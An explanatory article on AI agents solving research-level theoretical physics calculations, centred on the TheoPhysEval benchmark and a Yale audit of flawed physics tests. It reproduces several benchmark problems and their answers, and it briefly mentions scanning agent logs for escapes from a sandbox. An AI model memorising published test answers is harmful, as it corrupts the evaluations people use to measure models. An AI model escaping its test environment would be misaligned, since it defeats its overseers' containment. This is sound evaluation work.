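# How AI performs theoretical physicists' calculations, and what work is left for physicists

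## What the physicists said, and what a calculation is

AI systems can now do the well-posed calculations of theoretical physics, according to experts whom the journalist Dan Kagan-Kans interviewed in the autumn of 2026. A problem is well-posed when its statement gives enough information to determine a single answer. The experts disagree about how soon AI will take over the rest of a physicist's work and whether physicists should be glad if it does. Theoretical physicists write down laws that nature might obey and use mathematics to work out what those laws imply. Calculation has long taken up a large share of their time.

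The newsletter Understanding AI published Kagan-Kans's interviews on 17 November as *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026). Kagan-Kans interviewed Suvrat Raju, of the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bengaluru, and "half a dozen other theoretical physicists". Huxiu's *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the interviews with some later news added, quotes six people by name: Raju; Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin; Juan Maldacena, one of the most cited theorists alive; Matthew Schwartz of Harvard; Daniel Harlow of MIT; and Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist also at Austin.

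All of them told Kagan-Kans that AI was beginning to transform the field, but Raju makes the strongest claim about calculations. He had collected 50 unpublished problems from colleagues, an AI system solved nearly all of them, and he concluded: "We've kind of hit the ceiling of well-defined calculations that people can do." Maldacena says only that he uses AI for some calculations and for searching the literature, and that he sees more and more colleagues getting help with "calculations that in the past were maybe too long". This could be true even if AI were a fairly unreliable assistant. The speakers disagree about the work that is not calculation. By Huxiu's account, Schwartz expects AI to manage most of the creative steps by the summer of 2027, while Harlow sees no machine check that could certify a theory of quantum gravity, the still missing theory that would reconcile quantum mechanics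 with Einstein's account of gravity.

Headlines have tended to blur the difference between calculation and the rest of a theorist's work. Kagan-Kans's subtitle reads "AI can now do the calculations." Two weeks later, the Russian site InoSMI translated a New York Times article by Kenneth Chang on whether physics would follow mathematics, and ran it under a headline that described AI as powerless in the field, *Определена отрасль знаний, где ИИ бессилен* (2026). Chang's article makes the milder point that physics is in a different situation from mathematics. To make sense of both headlines, a reader has to know which part of a theorist's work is calculation.

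### From a theory to a number

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan, Raju and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the 50 problems, describes that work as a sequence. The field's main aim is to construct theories of the physical world. Someone then has to ask the right question of a theory and turn that question into a concrete calculation. Physicists have a problem with a verifiable answer only at that late stage. Such an answer is usually a number or a formula, and others can check it against a known solution or by an independent method. The last steps are to do the calculation, check it and publish it.

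A pendulum is enough to show where the calculation begins and ends. The theory is Newton's mechanics, plus the assumptions that the rod has no weight, the bob is a single point, and there is no air. Together these give one equation: the bob's angular acceleration is −(g/L) sin θ, where θ is the angle between the rod and the vertical, L is the length of the rod, and g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 metres per second squared).

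A physicist might ask whether a pendulum takes longer to complete a wide swing than a narrow one. Students learn in school that it doesn't. For small angles, measured in radians, sin θ is nearly equal to θ, and replacing one with the other gives a period of T₀ = 2π√(L/g), which does not depend on the size of the swing. To find out what happens when the swing is wide, the physicist has to ask something more specific, such as how many seconds a one-metre pendulum takes to return when it starts from rest at 60 degrees. This problem is well posed, so anyone who knows the mathematics can solve it without asking what the answer is for.

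Conservation of energy fixes how fast the pendulum moves at each angle:

(dθ/dt)² = (2g/L)(cos θ − cos θ₀)

Here θ₀ is the starting angle. Dividing each small step of angle by the speed gives the time that the step takes. Adding up the steps from the lowest point to θ₀ gives a quarter of the period. The sum is an integral with no solution in elementary functions, so the physicist either has a computer add it up numerically or expands it in powers of the starting angle:

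T = T₀ (1 + θ₀²/16 + 11θ₀⁴/3072 + …)

For the one-metre pendulum, the results in seconds are these:

| Starting angle | T₀ alone | With the θ₀² term | With the θ₀⁴ term as well | Numerical integral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 2.006 | 2.010 | 2.010 | 2.010 |
| 60° | 2.006 | 2.144 | 2.152 | 2.153 |
| 90° | 2.006 | 2.315 | 2.359 | 2.368 |

The calculation gives 2.153 seconds. We can check this by computing the number a second way, and here the series approaches the value of the integral as we add terms. The check matters because mistakes are easy to make and can be hard to see. Someone who wrote 8 instead of 16 in the first correction would get 2.281 seconds using that correction alone, yet the formula would still reduce to T₀ for tiny swings, which is the most natural test.

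Everything else in the example is a matter of judgement. Someone chose to ignore air resistance and calculate the period. How much the correction matters also depends on why they wanted the period. At 10 degrees the correction is only about 0.2 percent, but a clock calibrated for tiny swings would lose nearly three minutes a day if its pendulum swung at 10 degrees.

In research, this judgement can matter far more than the calculation. The physicist John Sous of Yale, who co-wrote a study that re-marked physics tests for AI, argues that the hardest part is usually deciding which calculations matter and which form of the question to tackle. Sous's *Is Physics Dead?* (2026) gives the example of Robert Laughlin, who in 1983 set out to explain the fractional quantum Hall effect, a pattern in the electrical behaviour of electrons held in a thin layer in a strong magnetic field. No computer could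 directly solve the equations for a vast number of electrons that repel one another. Laughlin instead guessed a single formula for the state of all the electrons, with the right symmetry and the right behaviour in limiting cases. The guess was correct and won him a Nobel Prize. Kenneth Wilson and Michael Fisher did something similar for phase transitions, the abrupt changes that matter undergoes at certain temperatures. They could not solve their problem in three dimensions, so they solved it in 4 − ε dimensions, treating ε as small, and then set ε equal to 1.

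Harlow estimates that he may have done 95 percent of the work by the time he can calculate anything, according to Huxiu's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026). He studies quantum gravity, where the questions themselves are unclear, so the figure is probably near the top of the range for theorists. Theorists also sometimes have to return to an earlier step. Chandra and colleagues point out that a chosen problem may turn out to be too hard, and a good researcher then finds a simpler one that is just as interesting. Replacing sin θ with θ is a very small example of this.

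### Why research calculations took days or years

Calculating took up much of a theorist's life, even if it comes late in the work and, in Harlow's case, is the lesser part of it. Huxiu lists typical tasks: working out scattering amplitudes, which physicists use to compute the probability that colliding particles produce a given outcome; doing the integrals that go into them; expanding an answer in a series of ever smaller corrections; and using symmetry to reduce a set of equations. Each task has fixed rules and an answer, but the derivation is long and easy to get wrong.

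The pendulum, one of the simplest physical systems, gives some idea of why. Its series is an expansion of this kind, and the coefficients after 11/3072 are 173/737,280 and 22,931/1,321,205,760. A theory with many interacting particles or with curved spacetime has far more terms at each stage, and an early sign error spoils everything after it. Kagan-Kans mentions a Turkish physicist who took a year and 500 pages to calculate the core of a doctoral thesis by hand. Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model from Anthropic, reproduced it in 10 hours.

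But much of the delay has nothing to do with algebra. Chandra and colleagues describe a problem about a black string, which is roughly a black hole stretched out along an extra dimension. The goal is to find the Page time, the moment in a black hole's evaporation when information starts to come back out. The problem statement is only a few lines long, and to understand it a physicist would probably have to find an earlier paper that treats a similar case in five-dimensional spacetime. The physicist then rewrites that paper's equations for four dimensions, which is straightforward but needs care. The new equations can't be solved on paper, and a computer program that tried to solve them directly would fail at the end points. So the physicist works out an approximate solution near each end point, then writes code that tries starting values until the pieces in between fit together.

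Raju, an author of the earlier paper, needed about a day for this. The team estimates that before modern AI only a small number of experts knew both the physics and the numerical methods, and that they would have needed several days because they would first have had to reconstruct the old calculation. Another of the 50 problems concerns air or water flowing over a flat plate, and a third concerns a class of quantum materials. A specialist in any one of these subjects would be unlikely to know even the vocabulary of the other two, so outsiders had a harder time than the experts. Physicists spent a good part of the time finding formulas, learning what the symbols meant and adapting someone else's method before they did any new mathematics.

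### Models, agents and harnesses

The AI systems that now search, read, code and do algebra have more than one part. The central part is a large language model, or model for short, which is an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and produces text, mathematics and code. A model on its own can write out the pendulum series, or a program to compute the integral, but it cannot run the program. For that it needs a harness, which is software that gives the model tools and keeps it working. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are harnesses. A model and a harness together are called an agent.

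Given the pendulum problem, an agent's model might first write a short program for the integral. The harness runs the program and passes the output, 2.153, back to the model as new text. The model then compares this number with the series and either writes an answer or, if the two disagree, writes another program. This loop can repeat many times with nobody watching. Because so much depends on the harness, a test score measures the model and harness together. Chandra and colleagues note that the same models might do better in other harnesses.

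Companies measure and price this work in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most of the tokens are input to the model. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model running in Codex, processed about 37 million tokens on the 50 problems and wrote fewer than one million of them. The rest included web pages and the output of its own programs. A set of problems like Raju's, with a fixed rule for scoring the answers, is called a benchmark, and researchers use benchmarks to compare AI systems.

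### The interviews as evidence

Kagan-Kans spoke to a handful of people and chose them, as a journalist would, because they were eminent and had something to say about AI. Several are unusually heavy users. Karch keeps agents running day and night, and OpenAI gives him an expensive subscription for free. According to Huxiu, Anthropic has given Schwartz extra tokens. This doesn't make their reports false, and they may well have been enthusiastic before they received the gifts. But physicists who tried an agent, found it useless and went back to pencil and paper were unlikely to be in such a sample.

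Raju and Karch co-wrote the benchmark paper, so their testimony does not independently confirm its results. Five of the six named speakers are physicists, and all five work on quantum fields, gravity or both; *Daniel Harlow's website* lists both as his subject. The benchmark paper also covers fluids, materials and biological physics, on which the interviews offer little evidence.

Some of the testimony deserves extra weight because it goes against the speaker's pride or enthusiasm. Karch admitted to Kagan-Kans that he had written one of the answers in Raju's collection that turned out to be subtly wrong. Schwartz is enthusiastic about AI, but he wrote in *Vibe physics*, his account on Anthropic's site of a research project with Claude, that "AI is not doing end-to-end science yet."

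At a meeting that Physics World reported in March 2026, Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking in a personal capacity, answered Schwartz directly. He said that asking questions was the essence of good physics and so far entirely a human domain. Sarah Demers of Yale is leading the American Physical Society's work on a policy statement about AI. In Quanta Magazine's *In an age of AI a physicist seeks what endures* (2026), she describes colleagues asking what it means to do physics research at all. Neither disputes that agents can calculate, but even a candid expert can only guess from memory how often agents get a calculation right. Measuring that requires giving them problems whose answers are known but have never been public.

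## The test of 50 unpublished problems

The 50 problems of TheoPhysEval grew out of one that Raju had solved but never published. In the spring of 2026 (in May, according to Huxiu), he gave it to a leading AI model to see whether the model could calculate the answer. He needed a problem that had never been online, because a model trained on most of the internet may remember the answer to anything physicists have discussed there. The model got it wrong, but Kagan-Kans reports that it did better than Raju had expected. According to another Huxiu article, it needed only a few hints to reach the right answer. Raju and a colleague decided to turn the experiment into a benchmark.

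### Collecting the problems

They asked other theorists for similar results, real findings that nobody had got round to writing up. Each problem had to be unpublished and at the level of current research, with an answer that somebody could verify. Raju wrote that contributors either gave up a possible publication or carried out a small research project just for the test. Chandra and colleagues, a group of 35 authors, estimate that a world expert working without AI would need about a day or less for a typical problem, and that an expert in a neighbouring specialty would need considerably longer.

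The problems fall under 11 themes. Five problems belong to classical physics, five to random processes and biology, and three to the statistical physics of systems out of equilibrium. Four build on one another in sequence, from the electrons of single atoms to the compound magnesium diboride. Half of the 50 problems concern quantum fields, particles or gravity. In the other half, one problem is to calculate how large a water sample a biologist needs to detect a microbe 95 percent of the time. Another involves a game in which two players hide in three holes and take turns calling air strikes on each other.

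The prompts vary as much as the subjects. Some include a page of definitions and sign conventions, while others read like a note to a colleague. In a problem about the energy arriving from a distant astronomical event, the writer tells the solver to normalise two functions and adds, "I haven't done that."

Many of the answers were formulas, which are awkward to mark, because two correct derivations can end in expressions that look quite different. The team therefore converted formulas into numbers by fixing the values of the symbols. A problem about a computer simulation of a fluid under shear shows how this works. The simulation includes a friction-like term, α, which holds the energy of the particles' motion constant, and the solver has to find how α changes with time during one part of the calculation. The answer is

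α(t) = (C₀ + ct) / (1 + 2C₀t + ct²), with c = C₁ + 2C₀²

where C₀ is the value of α at the start and C₁ is its initial rate of change. The prompt then asks for α at t = 2 when C₀ = 0.75 and C₁ = 0.25. This makes c equal to 1.375, and α comes to 3.5/9.5, or 0.368. Somebody who dropped the 2 from the expression for c would get 0.328 and fail. All five agents in the study got this one right.

The conversion can produce strange questions. In one gravity problem, k can only be −1, 0 or +1, depending on the shape of spacetime, but the solver must find two radii for k = 3. A solver with the right formula can still substitute 3 for k, even though no spacetime in the problem has that value.

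### The black-string problem, step by step

The black-string problem places the string in a four-dimensional model universe (three dimensions of space and one of time) with constant negative curvature. Two walls, called branes, bound the region. Each is tilted π/10 (18 degrees) from the vertical, and they meet along an edge that the prompt calls the defect. The solver must find the Page time, in units where the black string's temperature is 1/(2π).

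In theories of this type, physicists can calculate entropy from geometry. The entropy here measures how strongly the two parts of the system are entangled, and it is proportional to the area of the smallest surface that satisfies certain conditions. Two surfaces meet these conditions. One passes through the horizon, from the defect on one side to a matching defect on the other, and its area grows with time. The other runs from the defect to a brane, and its area stays the same. The growing area starts out smaller, so the entropy rises until the two areas are equal, at the Page time, and then levels off. Both areas are infinite because both surfaces reach the edge of space, but the solver needs only the difference between them, which is finite.

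The task is to compare two areas. The solver starts from the 2021 paper by Raju, Karch and others on the five-dimensional case and adapts its equations to four dimensions. In the usual coordinates, for example, the factor that vanishes at the horizon changes from 1 − u³ to 1 − u². Such changes are easy to miss, and two of the weaker agents used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

Near each end point, the solver works out the surface's shape by hand as a series, then starts the program a short distance away. The program tries a value for an unknown starting condition, follows the surface across, calculates how far it misses the condition at the far end, and repeats with a new value. The same method could find the starting angle that gives a one-metre pendulum a period of 2.1 seconds. Ten degrees gives 2.010 seconds and 60 degrees gives 2.153, so the angle lies in between, and a few more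 guesses would find it more precisely.

Solving this problem requires knowing the physics, reading carefully and handling a delicate numerical calculation, but it doesn't require a new idea. Only two of the five agents solved it. GPT-6 Astra read and wrote about half a million tokens on the problem. DeepSeek's agent used 152 million, roughly 290 times as many, and still got the wrong answer.

### How the agents took the test

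Each agent received one prompt per problem and no hints. The team tested GPT-6 Astra in the Codex harness, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's own harness, Antigravity. It also tested two Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in Codex and GLM 5.3 in Claude Code. It used each model's highest reasoning setting. The Flash models come from their makers' cheaper lines, so their scores are a poor guide to how well Google's or DeepSeek's best models would have done.

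Every agent took the whole test under two sets of conditions. On the "realistic" track, it could search the web, read papers, and write and run programs, as it could for a working physicist. On the isolated track, it could still run programs but could not search the web. The team ran an automated check of the agents' logs for escapes from their closed environment and found none.

The computers were modest, with two virtual processors and four gigabytes of memory. The team did not limit tokens or money, but they stopped any agent that had not finished a problem in eight hours and recorded no answer. The four linked problems shared a 20-hour limit. Each agent ran the full set only once on each track, which matters because a model's output is partly random, and the same agent may solve a problem in one run and fail it in another.

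### Scores and costs

The table gives the final scores out of 50. Costs are at list prices, and both the costs and the intervals are for the runs with web search.

| Agent | With web search | Without | 95% interval | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 49 | 46 | 89.5–99.6% | $2.33 |
| Opus | 46 | 46 | 81–97% | $4.81 |
| Gemini | 34 | 31 | 54–79% | $1.90 |
| DeepSeek | 27 | 25 | 40–67% | $0.75 |
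| GLM | 21 | 26 | 29–56% | $6.23 |

The Wilson intervals, a standard choice for proportions near 0 or 100 percent, treat the 50 problems as a random draw from a large stock of similar ones. On that assumption, Astra's accuracy on the whole stock could plausibly be as low as about 90 percent. If anything, the intervals are too narrow, because some of the problems depend on one another. For example, GLM's agent made a sign error early in the chain of four problems, so it got all four wrong.

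Astra's lead over Opus is also less certain than it looks. Astra solved three problems that Opus missed, and Opus solved none that Astra missed. If the two were equally good, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that all three differences favored Astra. A few more runs would help show whether Astra is better. The team kept to a single run to save time and money, but another run of Astra with web search would have cost only about $116, and all ten runs together cost less than $1,200.

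Astra and Opus's lead over the other three agents is much harder to attribute to luck. All five agents solved 14 of the problems when they had web access. Only Astra and Opus solved another seven, and only Astra solved another three. The seven include the black-string problem and a calculation of wormholes in a ten-dimensional theory. Physicists may disagree about whether "AI" can do their calculations partly because they have tried different models.

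Astra's total bill was $116.28, or $2.37 per correct answer. The bill depends on how much text a model processes and what its maker charges. DeepSeek's agent used more than a billion tokens with web search, about 27 times as many as Astra, but its bill was a third of Astra's because its tokens are so cheap. GLM's figure in the table is notional, since the team used a subscription that cost $180 for both tracks. Astra's token use per problem ranged from about 60,000 for the sheared fluid to 5.8 million for a problem about heavy particles near a pair of vortices.

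### The experts' errors

Astra's score reached 49 only after experts corrected some of their own solutions. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, quotes a post in which Raju describes what happened. The first marking put Astra in the high eighties percent, with Opus not far behind. To learn what had gone wrong on the remaining problems, the team gave Astra the experts' solutions and asked it to find its mistakes. Astra replied that the mistakes were in the experts' solutions. The team went back to the experts, and several of them found subtle errors in their calculations. In each case, the corrected answer agreed with Astra's.

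On a test of 50 problems, a score in the high eighties means 43 or 44 correct answers, so the experts probably changed five or six answers. By the final answer key, the specialists who set the problems would have scored about 90 percent, even though they chose their own questions and had no eight-hour deadline. Karch, who wrote one of the faulty solutions, now sends Astra one of his old papers every day to look for errors he missed.

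In a talk in September, Raju said that leading models could solve about 60 percent of the problems, and in October the figure was 98 percent. New models account for some of the rise, but in September the set was still incomplete and the answer key probably still contained the errors that were later corrected, so the 60 percent may well have been too low.

Astra's objections showed the experts where to look, and the experts settled each case with a second calculation of their own. The economist Tabarrok therefore went a little too far when he concluded that the roles had reversed and that the AI's answers had become the standard for testing the experts. The experts had to decide because AI systems also report errors that do not exist. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) discusses a project that used Opus 5.5 to search published astrophysics papers and announced 872 major errors. The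 astrophysicist Paul Torrey looked at a few of these in papers he knew. The first supposed error was a paper's claim that simulations match observations, which Torrey thought was perhaps generous but supported by evidence. Durrett concludes that many of the supposed errors were the AI's own. A disagreement over a single number, such as those in TheoPhysEval, is easier to resolve than a complaint that a paper overstates its case.

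### The problem that no agent solved

The one problem that Astra missed comes with a picture of a curve. The solver has to find a differential equation (one that relates a quantity to its rates of change) that produces the curve. The equation must be autonomous, meaning that the time t does not appear in it on its own. It can have at most five terms, with round numbers between −1,000 and 1,000 as coefficients, and no derivatives above first order.

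The contributor had made the curve from this equation:

f′(t) = D^(1/5) f(t) − 5 D^(1/3) f(t) + 500 f(t − 1) + 550

The first two terms on the right are fractional derivatives. An ordinary first derivative is the rate of change of f, and a derivative of order zero is f itself. Mathematicians can also define derivatives of orders in between, such as 1/5 and 1/3, which depend on the whole history of f since the start. The next term is a delay, which makes the current rate of change depend on the value of f one unit of time ago. The wording of the prompt allows both kinds of term, since 1/5 and 1/3 are not greater than 1, but few physicists who read "differential equation" would think of either.

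The answer is also hard to see in the curve itself. The contributor held f at −1.1 before t = 0, so the delay term equals 500 × (−1.1), or −550, for the first unit of time. This cancels the 550 at the end of the equation, so neither term affects the first stretch of the curve.

Chandra and colleagues concede that the problem might seem unfair. A solver can hardly recover the equation that someone invented to plot a curve, and the solution is not unique. The team would have accepted any equation that fitted the curve well by eye, but no agent found one. They kept the problem because researchers meet noisy or imprecise data and sometimes have to bend their starting assumptions to explain it. Astra gave up early, after spending 42 cents, and Opus failed after spending $16.72. In a chat outside the test, Astra guessed that the equation needed fractional derivatives and a delay, but it did not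 search thoroughly enough to find the coefficients. It seems fair to call this a trick question, as Kagan-Kans more or less does, and without it Astra would have scored 49 out of 49.

### Objections to the result

The experts re-examined their solutions only where an agent disagreed with them, so corrections to the answer key could raise Astra's score but could hardly lower it. If Astra and an expert had both made the same mistake, nobody would have had a reason to check. In a stricter procedure, a second expert would have reworked all 50 problems without seeing either answer. However, Astra scored in the high eighties even with the uncorrected key, and two independent calculations seldom arrive at the same wrong number unless both relied on the same faulty source or the problem invites a particular mistake.

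The answer key may not be fully independent of Astra's answers, because some contributors had used AI in their own work on the problems. Two models may make the same mistake, so a match with an answer that another model helped produce is weaker evidence that Astra is right. The disputed solutions lessen this concern, because Astra disagreed with the key there and turned out to be right.

Marking was based mainly on final answers. A solver is unlikely to hit on 0.368 by accident, but a few problems include a part that asks only for a 1 or a 0, where a wrong argument can still lead to the right answer. Some problems also asked for a proof or derivation, and checking a number doesn't establish whether that part was sound. Chandra and colleagues say that in their experience Astra often gets the intermediate physics right too, but they did not measure this. They advise readers who want a detailed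 solution to ask a model that has solved the problem. At least one prompt was also not fully well posed. The wormhole problem left some conventions open, and the team allowed for the agents' different choices.

A more basic limitation is that the problems apply known techniques. An expert had to be able to find each answer, usually in about a day, so suitable methods already existed. A perfect score would be little evidence that an agent could invent a new method or manage a project that takes months. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) tests agents on 56 tasks that 42 physicists drew from their own research. The agents have to review the literature, plan the work, carry it out and write a paper. None of the 26 combinations of model and settings passed more than 46 of its 168 attempts, or 27 percent.

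The authors largely accept this. They present TheoPhysEval as a test of one part of research, and say that agents cannot yet take on a major problem by themselves and show little taste in choosing new ones. But they defend the difficulty of their problems. Although Astra does far worse on CritPt, another set of research-level problems, they judge their own problems to be harder on average and suspect inaccurate marking elsewhere. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026) supports that suspicion with an expert audit.

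They also answer the opposite complaint, that they could have made the test harder. The team could have lowered the scores by writing more problems like the one with the curve, but they wanted the set to represent the difficult calculations that physicists actually meet. This seems to conflict with Huxiu's unsourced statement that the problems had to become harder with each new generation of models.

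### What the agents knew without the web

Removing web search lowered the five agents' combined score only from 177 to 174 correct answers out of 250. A physicist without web search would have had great difficulty, because many of the problems depend on detailed formulas from earlier papers, and in most cases the prompt did not supply them.

Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. The similar totals are not enough to prove this, because an agent might derive a formula from first principles instead of recalling it, and because many individual results changed in both directions. Opus solved 46 problems on each track, but it gained two without the web and lost two others. GLM's result changed on 17 of the 50 problems. Its better score without the web comes largely from the chain of four, which it failed with web access and solved without.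 On the other 46 problems, it solved 21 with the web and 22 without.

Better evidence comes from a problem about waves in a spacetime that resembles a black hole but has no horizon. The task is to find the two lowest frequencies, but the prompt identifies the spacetime only by reference to a 2016 paper and gives k = 1, m = 0 and n = 3 without defining these symbols. Because another author's notation cannot be derived from first principles, the team considers the problem impossible for a human who has not looked at the paper, yet Astra and Opus both solved it offline. They also solved the black-string problem offline, without being able to look up the five-dimensional calculation. Astra used only 153,000 tokens for this, less than a third of what it used with the web.

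The test is still valid despite this kind of memory, because the answers were unpublished, so a model could not have memorised them, and experts also rely on years of remembered reading. But the memory affects how to interpret the scores, because part of the agents' advantage over a physicist from a neighbouring field is that they have already read the papers in the problem's field. They should do less well where that literature is thin or wrong.

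Physicists still have no reason to turn off web access when using AI for a calculation. Without it, Astra missed three more problems and wrongly labeled two of them unsolvable. Web access does carry a small risk, since Opus once copied the starting data from a published paper when the prompt had specified different data.

### Why there will be no second version

TheoPhysEval was saturated before its release, meaning that the best systems already scored too high for the benchmark to be used to distinguish between them. Raju told Kagan-Kans that he slept badly for a couple of nights after learning the result, out of astonishment, excitement and fear. He also said that he does not plan a second version.

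His reason is that contributors had already submitted the hardest problems they could. An examiner has to know the right answer to mark a reply, and for a calculation this normally means that someone has already done it. Harder questions exist, but they are open research problems. Physicists might learn something by giving them to an agent, but Raju does not count this as an evaluation because there is no known answer to check the reply against.

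The existing set will also lose value as a test of new models. The team has put the full prompts and solutions on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models and data, so that others can repeat the runs. Future models may train on them and would then have seen the solutions, which Raju chose the first problem to avoid. A new set of the same difficulty would avoid this, but its answer key could also contain mistakes like those found during the first marking. If experts get about one in ten of their own problems wrong and the best agent misses one in 50, most of the disagreements between them will come from mistakes in the key.

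## Why other physics tests give lower scores

Faulty answer keys also help to explain why AI scores much lower on other physics tests. Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems in TheoPhysEval, but OpenAI's models have scored only about a third on CritPt, and the best agents do even worse on FrontierPhysics. CritPt's low scores seem to come largely from flawed questions, unreliable marking and limits on the models' tools. FrontierPhysics gives agents a much larger task than a calculation, and they usually fail at it.

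### CritPt

*Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*, by Zhu, Tian and colleagues, introduced the test in September 2025. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, more than 50 physicists wrote its 71 challenges, modelling them on original projects that a beginning researcher might take on. The challenges break down into about 190 smaller tasks. Software marks the answers, which may be lists of numbers, formulas or short programs. The problems were unpublished, and experts spent an average of more than 40 hours reviewing each one.

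In November 2025 the top score was 12.6 percent. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 32 percent, and Sous noted that the newer Astra did no better. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 35.7 percent on the *CritPt Benchmark* leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Taken at face value, these scores mean that the best models fail nearly two-thirds of the problems.

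Physicists who used the models in their own work had a much better opinion of them than the test scores suggested. This mismatch led Sous and colleagues, most of them at Yale, to ask experts to review the models' wrong answers.

### Re-marking six tests

The Yale team chose six tests on which every question should have one definite answer. Three of them, UGPhysics, PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, consist mainly of exercises and exam questions. Experts wrote the questions for the other three: CritPt, the physics part of the general test Humanity's Last Exam, and CMT-Benchmark, which covers the theory of condensed matter (solids and liquids).

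For four of the tests, all except CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, the team reviewed only the questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed. The model attempted 502 questions, 202 from Humanity's Last Exam and 100 from each of the other three tests. It had up to five tries at each question on Humanity's Last Exam and PHYBench, and one try on the other two. Under the original marking, it gave at least one correct answer to 252 questions and none to the other 250.

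Physics PhD students then looked at one rejected answer to each of the 250 questions. They decided that the question or its reference solution was defective in 143 cases, and that the marking software had rejected a correct answer in 95. They attributed the remaining 12, about 5 percent, to errors by the model.

Some correct answers are marked wrong. In one PHYBench question, the solver has to find the tension in a rope that holds three balls together while a fourth rests on top of them. Each ball weighs P. GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6), and the reference solution was √6P/18. Both equal about 0.136P, but the marking software compared how the two formulas were written and gave the model no marks.

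A faulty question can be harder to spot. One in UGPhysics concerns a particle of mass m on a spring that pulls it back with force −kx, where x is its distance from the rest position. Friction slows the particle with a force of r times its speed. At the critical value r₀ = 2√(mk), friction is just strong enough to prevent oscillation. The question is whether the particle could ever return to the rest position sooner with r below r₀. The reference answer was no, but GPT-5.6 Sol answered yes.

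We can check this by choosing units in which m and k are both 1, so that r₀ is 2, and releasing the particle from rest at x = 1. With critical friction, its position is

x(t) = (1 + t) e^(−t)

This gets ever closer to zero but never reaches it. With half as much friction, the position is

x(t) = e^(−t/2) [cos(ωt) + sin(ωt)/√3], with ω = √3/2

which is zero at t = 4π/(3√3), or about 2.42. At that moment the particle with critical friction still has 30 percent of the way to go. The model was therefore right. The particle with less friction then overshoots and has to come back, and critical friction is the quickest way to settle without overshooting. The person who wrote the question may have had this in mind, as the reviewer suggested, but the question didn't say so.

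CritPt needed a different procedure, because its official solutions are secret and its grading server reports only a total score. Specialists solved 56 of the 70 leaderboard challenges themselves and compared the model's answers with theirs. They found faults in 21 of these challenges, despite the hours of review they had received. For example, one challenge is to calculate the energy of a lattice of quantum spins, but it doesn't specify which of two common conventions to use, and the choice changes the energy by a factor of four. The specialists repaired 19 of the faulty challenges and dropped the other two.

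The table shows GPT-5.6 Sol's average score on each test before and after the corrections.

| Test | Questions before | Score before | Questions after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 | 26.5% | 87 | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 13.0% | 74 | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 83.0% | 82 | 92.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (physics) | 202 | 47.3% | 116 | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 61.0% | 49 | 87.2% |
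| CritPt | 70 | 32.3% | 54 | 87.5% |

The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) reported that one model's score on CritPt rose from about 32 percent to 94.4 percent. The earlier score is an average, but the 94.4 percent counts a challenge as solved if any one of four attempts succeeded, so 87.5 percent is the fairer figure to compare with the earlier score.

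### How far to trust the new scores

The PhD students who reviewed the 250 rejected answers saw the model's answer and an AI's preliminary review before reaching a verdict. This may well have swayed some of them. Agreeing with a fluent derivation takes much less effort than redoing it, and a reviewer who already suspects that a question is ambiguous can usually find some ambiguity in it. No group of students reviewed the same questions without seeing the model's answers, so the size of the effect is unknown.

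The disagreements between reviewers give some idea of how much this could matter. Two students independently reviewed 196 of the questions and disagreed about 56. In 34 of these disputes, both students agreed that the model had made no error and differed only on whether the question or the marking was at fault. In the other 22, one student thought the model had made an error. A third review settled every dispute. If it had found a model error in all 22, the model would still have been at fault in at most 34 of the 250 cases, or 14 percent. This calculation doesn't account for cases in which the AI's review misled both students in the same way. But many of the verdicts are as easy to check as those on the rope and the spring, and I doubt that persuasion accounts for most of them.

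The review of CritPt and CMT-Benchmark was better in one respect, because the team asked specialists to outline their own approach before reading any reference solution. But only one specialist handled each problem, and specialists could use AI tools as long as they verified the results themselves. A specialist who relied on a model to derive the new reference solution might have repeated that model's mistake.

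The count of 12 real errors is also a minimum. Reviewers blamed the question whenever it was defective, even if the model had also made a mistake. Nobody reviewed the 252 accepted answers, some of which may have matched a wrong reference solution.

This one-sidedness matters most for Humanity's Last Exam, where GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 95 correct answers out of 202 before the corrections and about 91 out of 116 afterwards. The score rose because the team removed 86 questions, all of which the model had failed in the run used for the audit. Looking for defective questions only among the model's failures tends to inflate its score, although removing defective questions is reasonable in itself. Sous and colleagues reply that the model had often solved the removed questions correctly and failed only because the reference solution was wrong. On PHYBench, by contrast, the model went from about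 27 correct answers out of 100 to about 79 out of 87, and most of that rise came from better marking.

CritPt is the hardest case to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6 percent on the 56 reviewed challenges before any repairs, so the repairs explain only a small part of the rise from 32 percent. The Yale team suspects that the official marking is at fault. But the team also let the model use tools through Codex, whereas Artificial Analysis runs models without a harness. A model that can't run a program is at a serious disadvantage on a numerical problem. The study doesn't separate these two explanations. CMT-Benchmark is clearer evidence that bad questions matter, because the team used the same marking procedure before and after the repairs, and the score rose by 26 points.

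Others have reached similar conclusions. Sous and colleagues cite an audit in which Anthropic corrected 31 of CritPt's problem statements and then measured a score of 88.4 percent for its own model, Fable 5.1. The CritPt team has released a revised version that lets models run code, and Artificial Analysis now uses the harder part of that version in its overall index of AI ability. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* also corrected errors in 42 percent of the problems in a well-known mathematics test.

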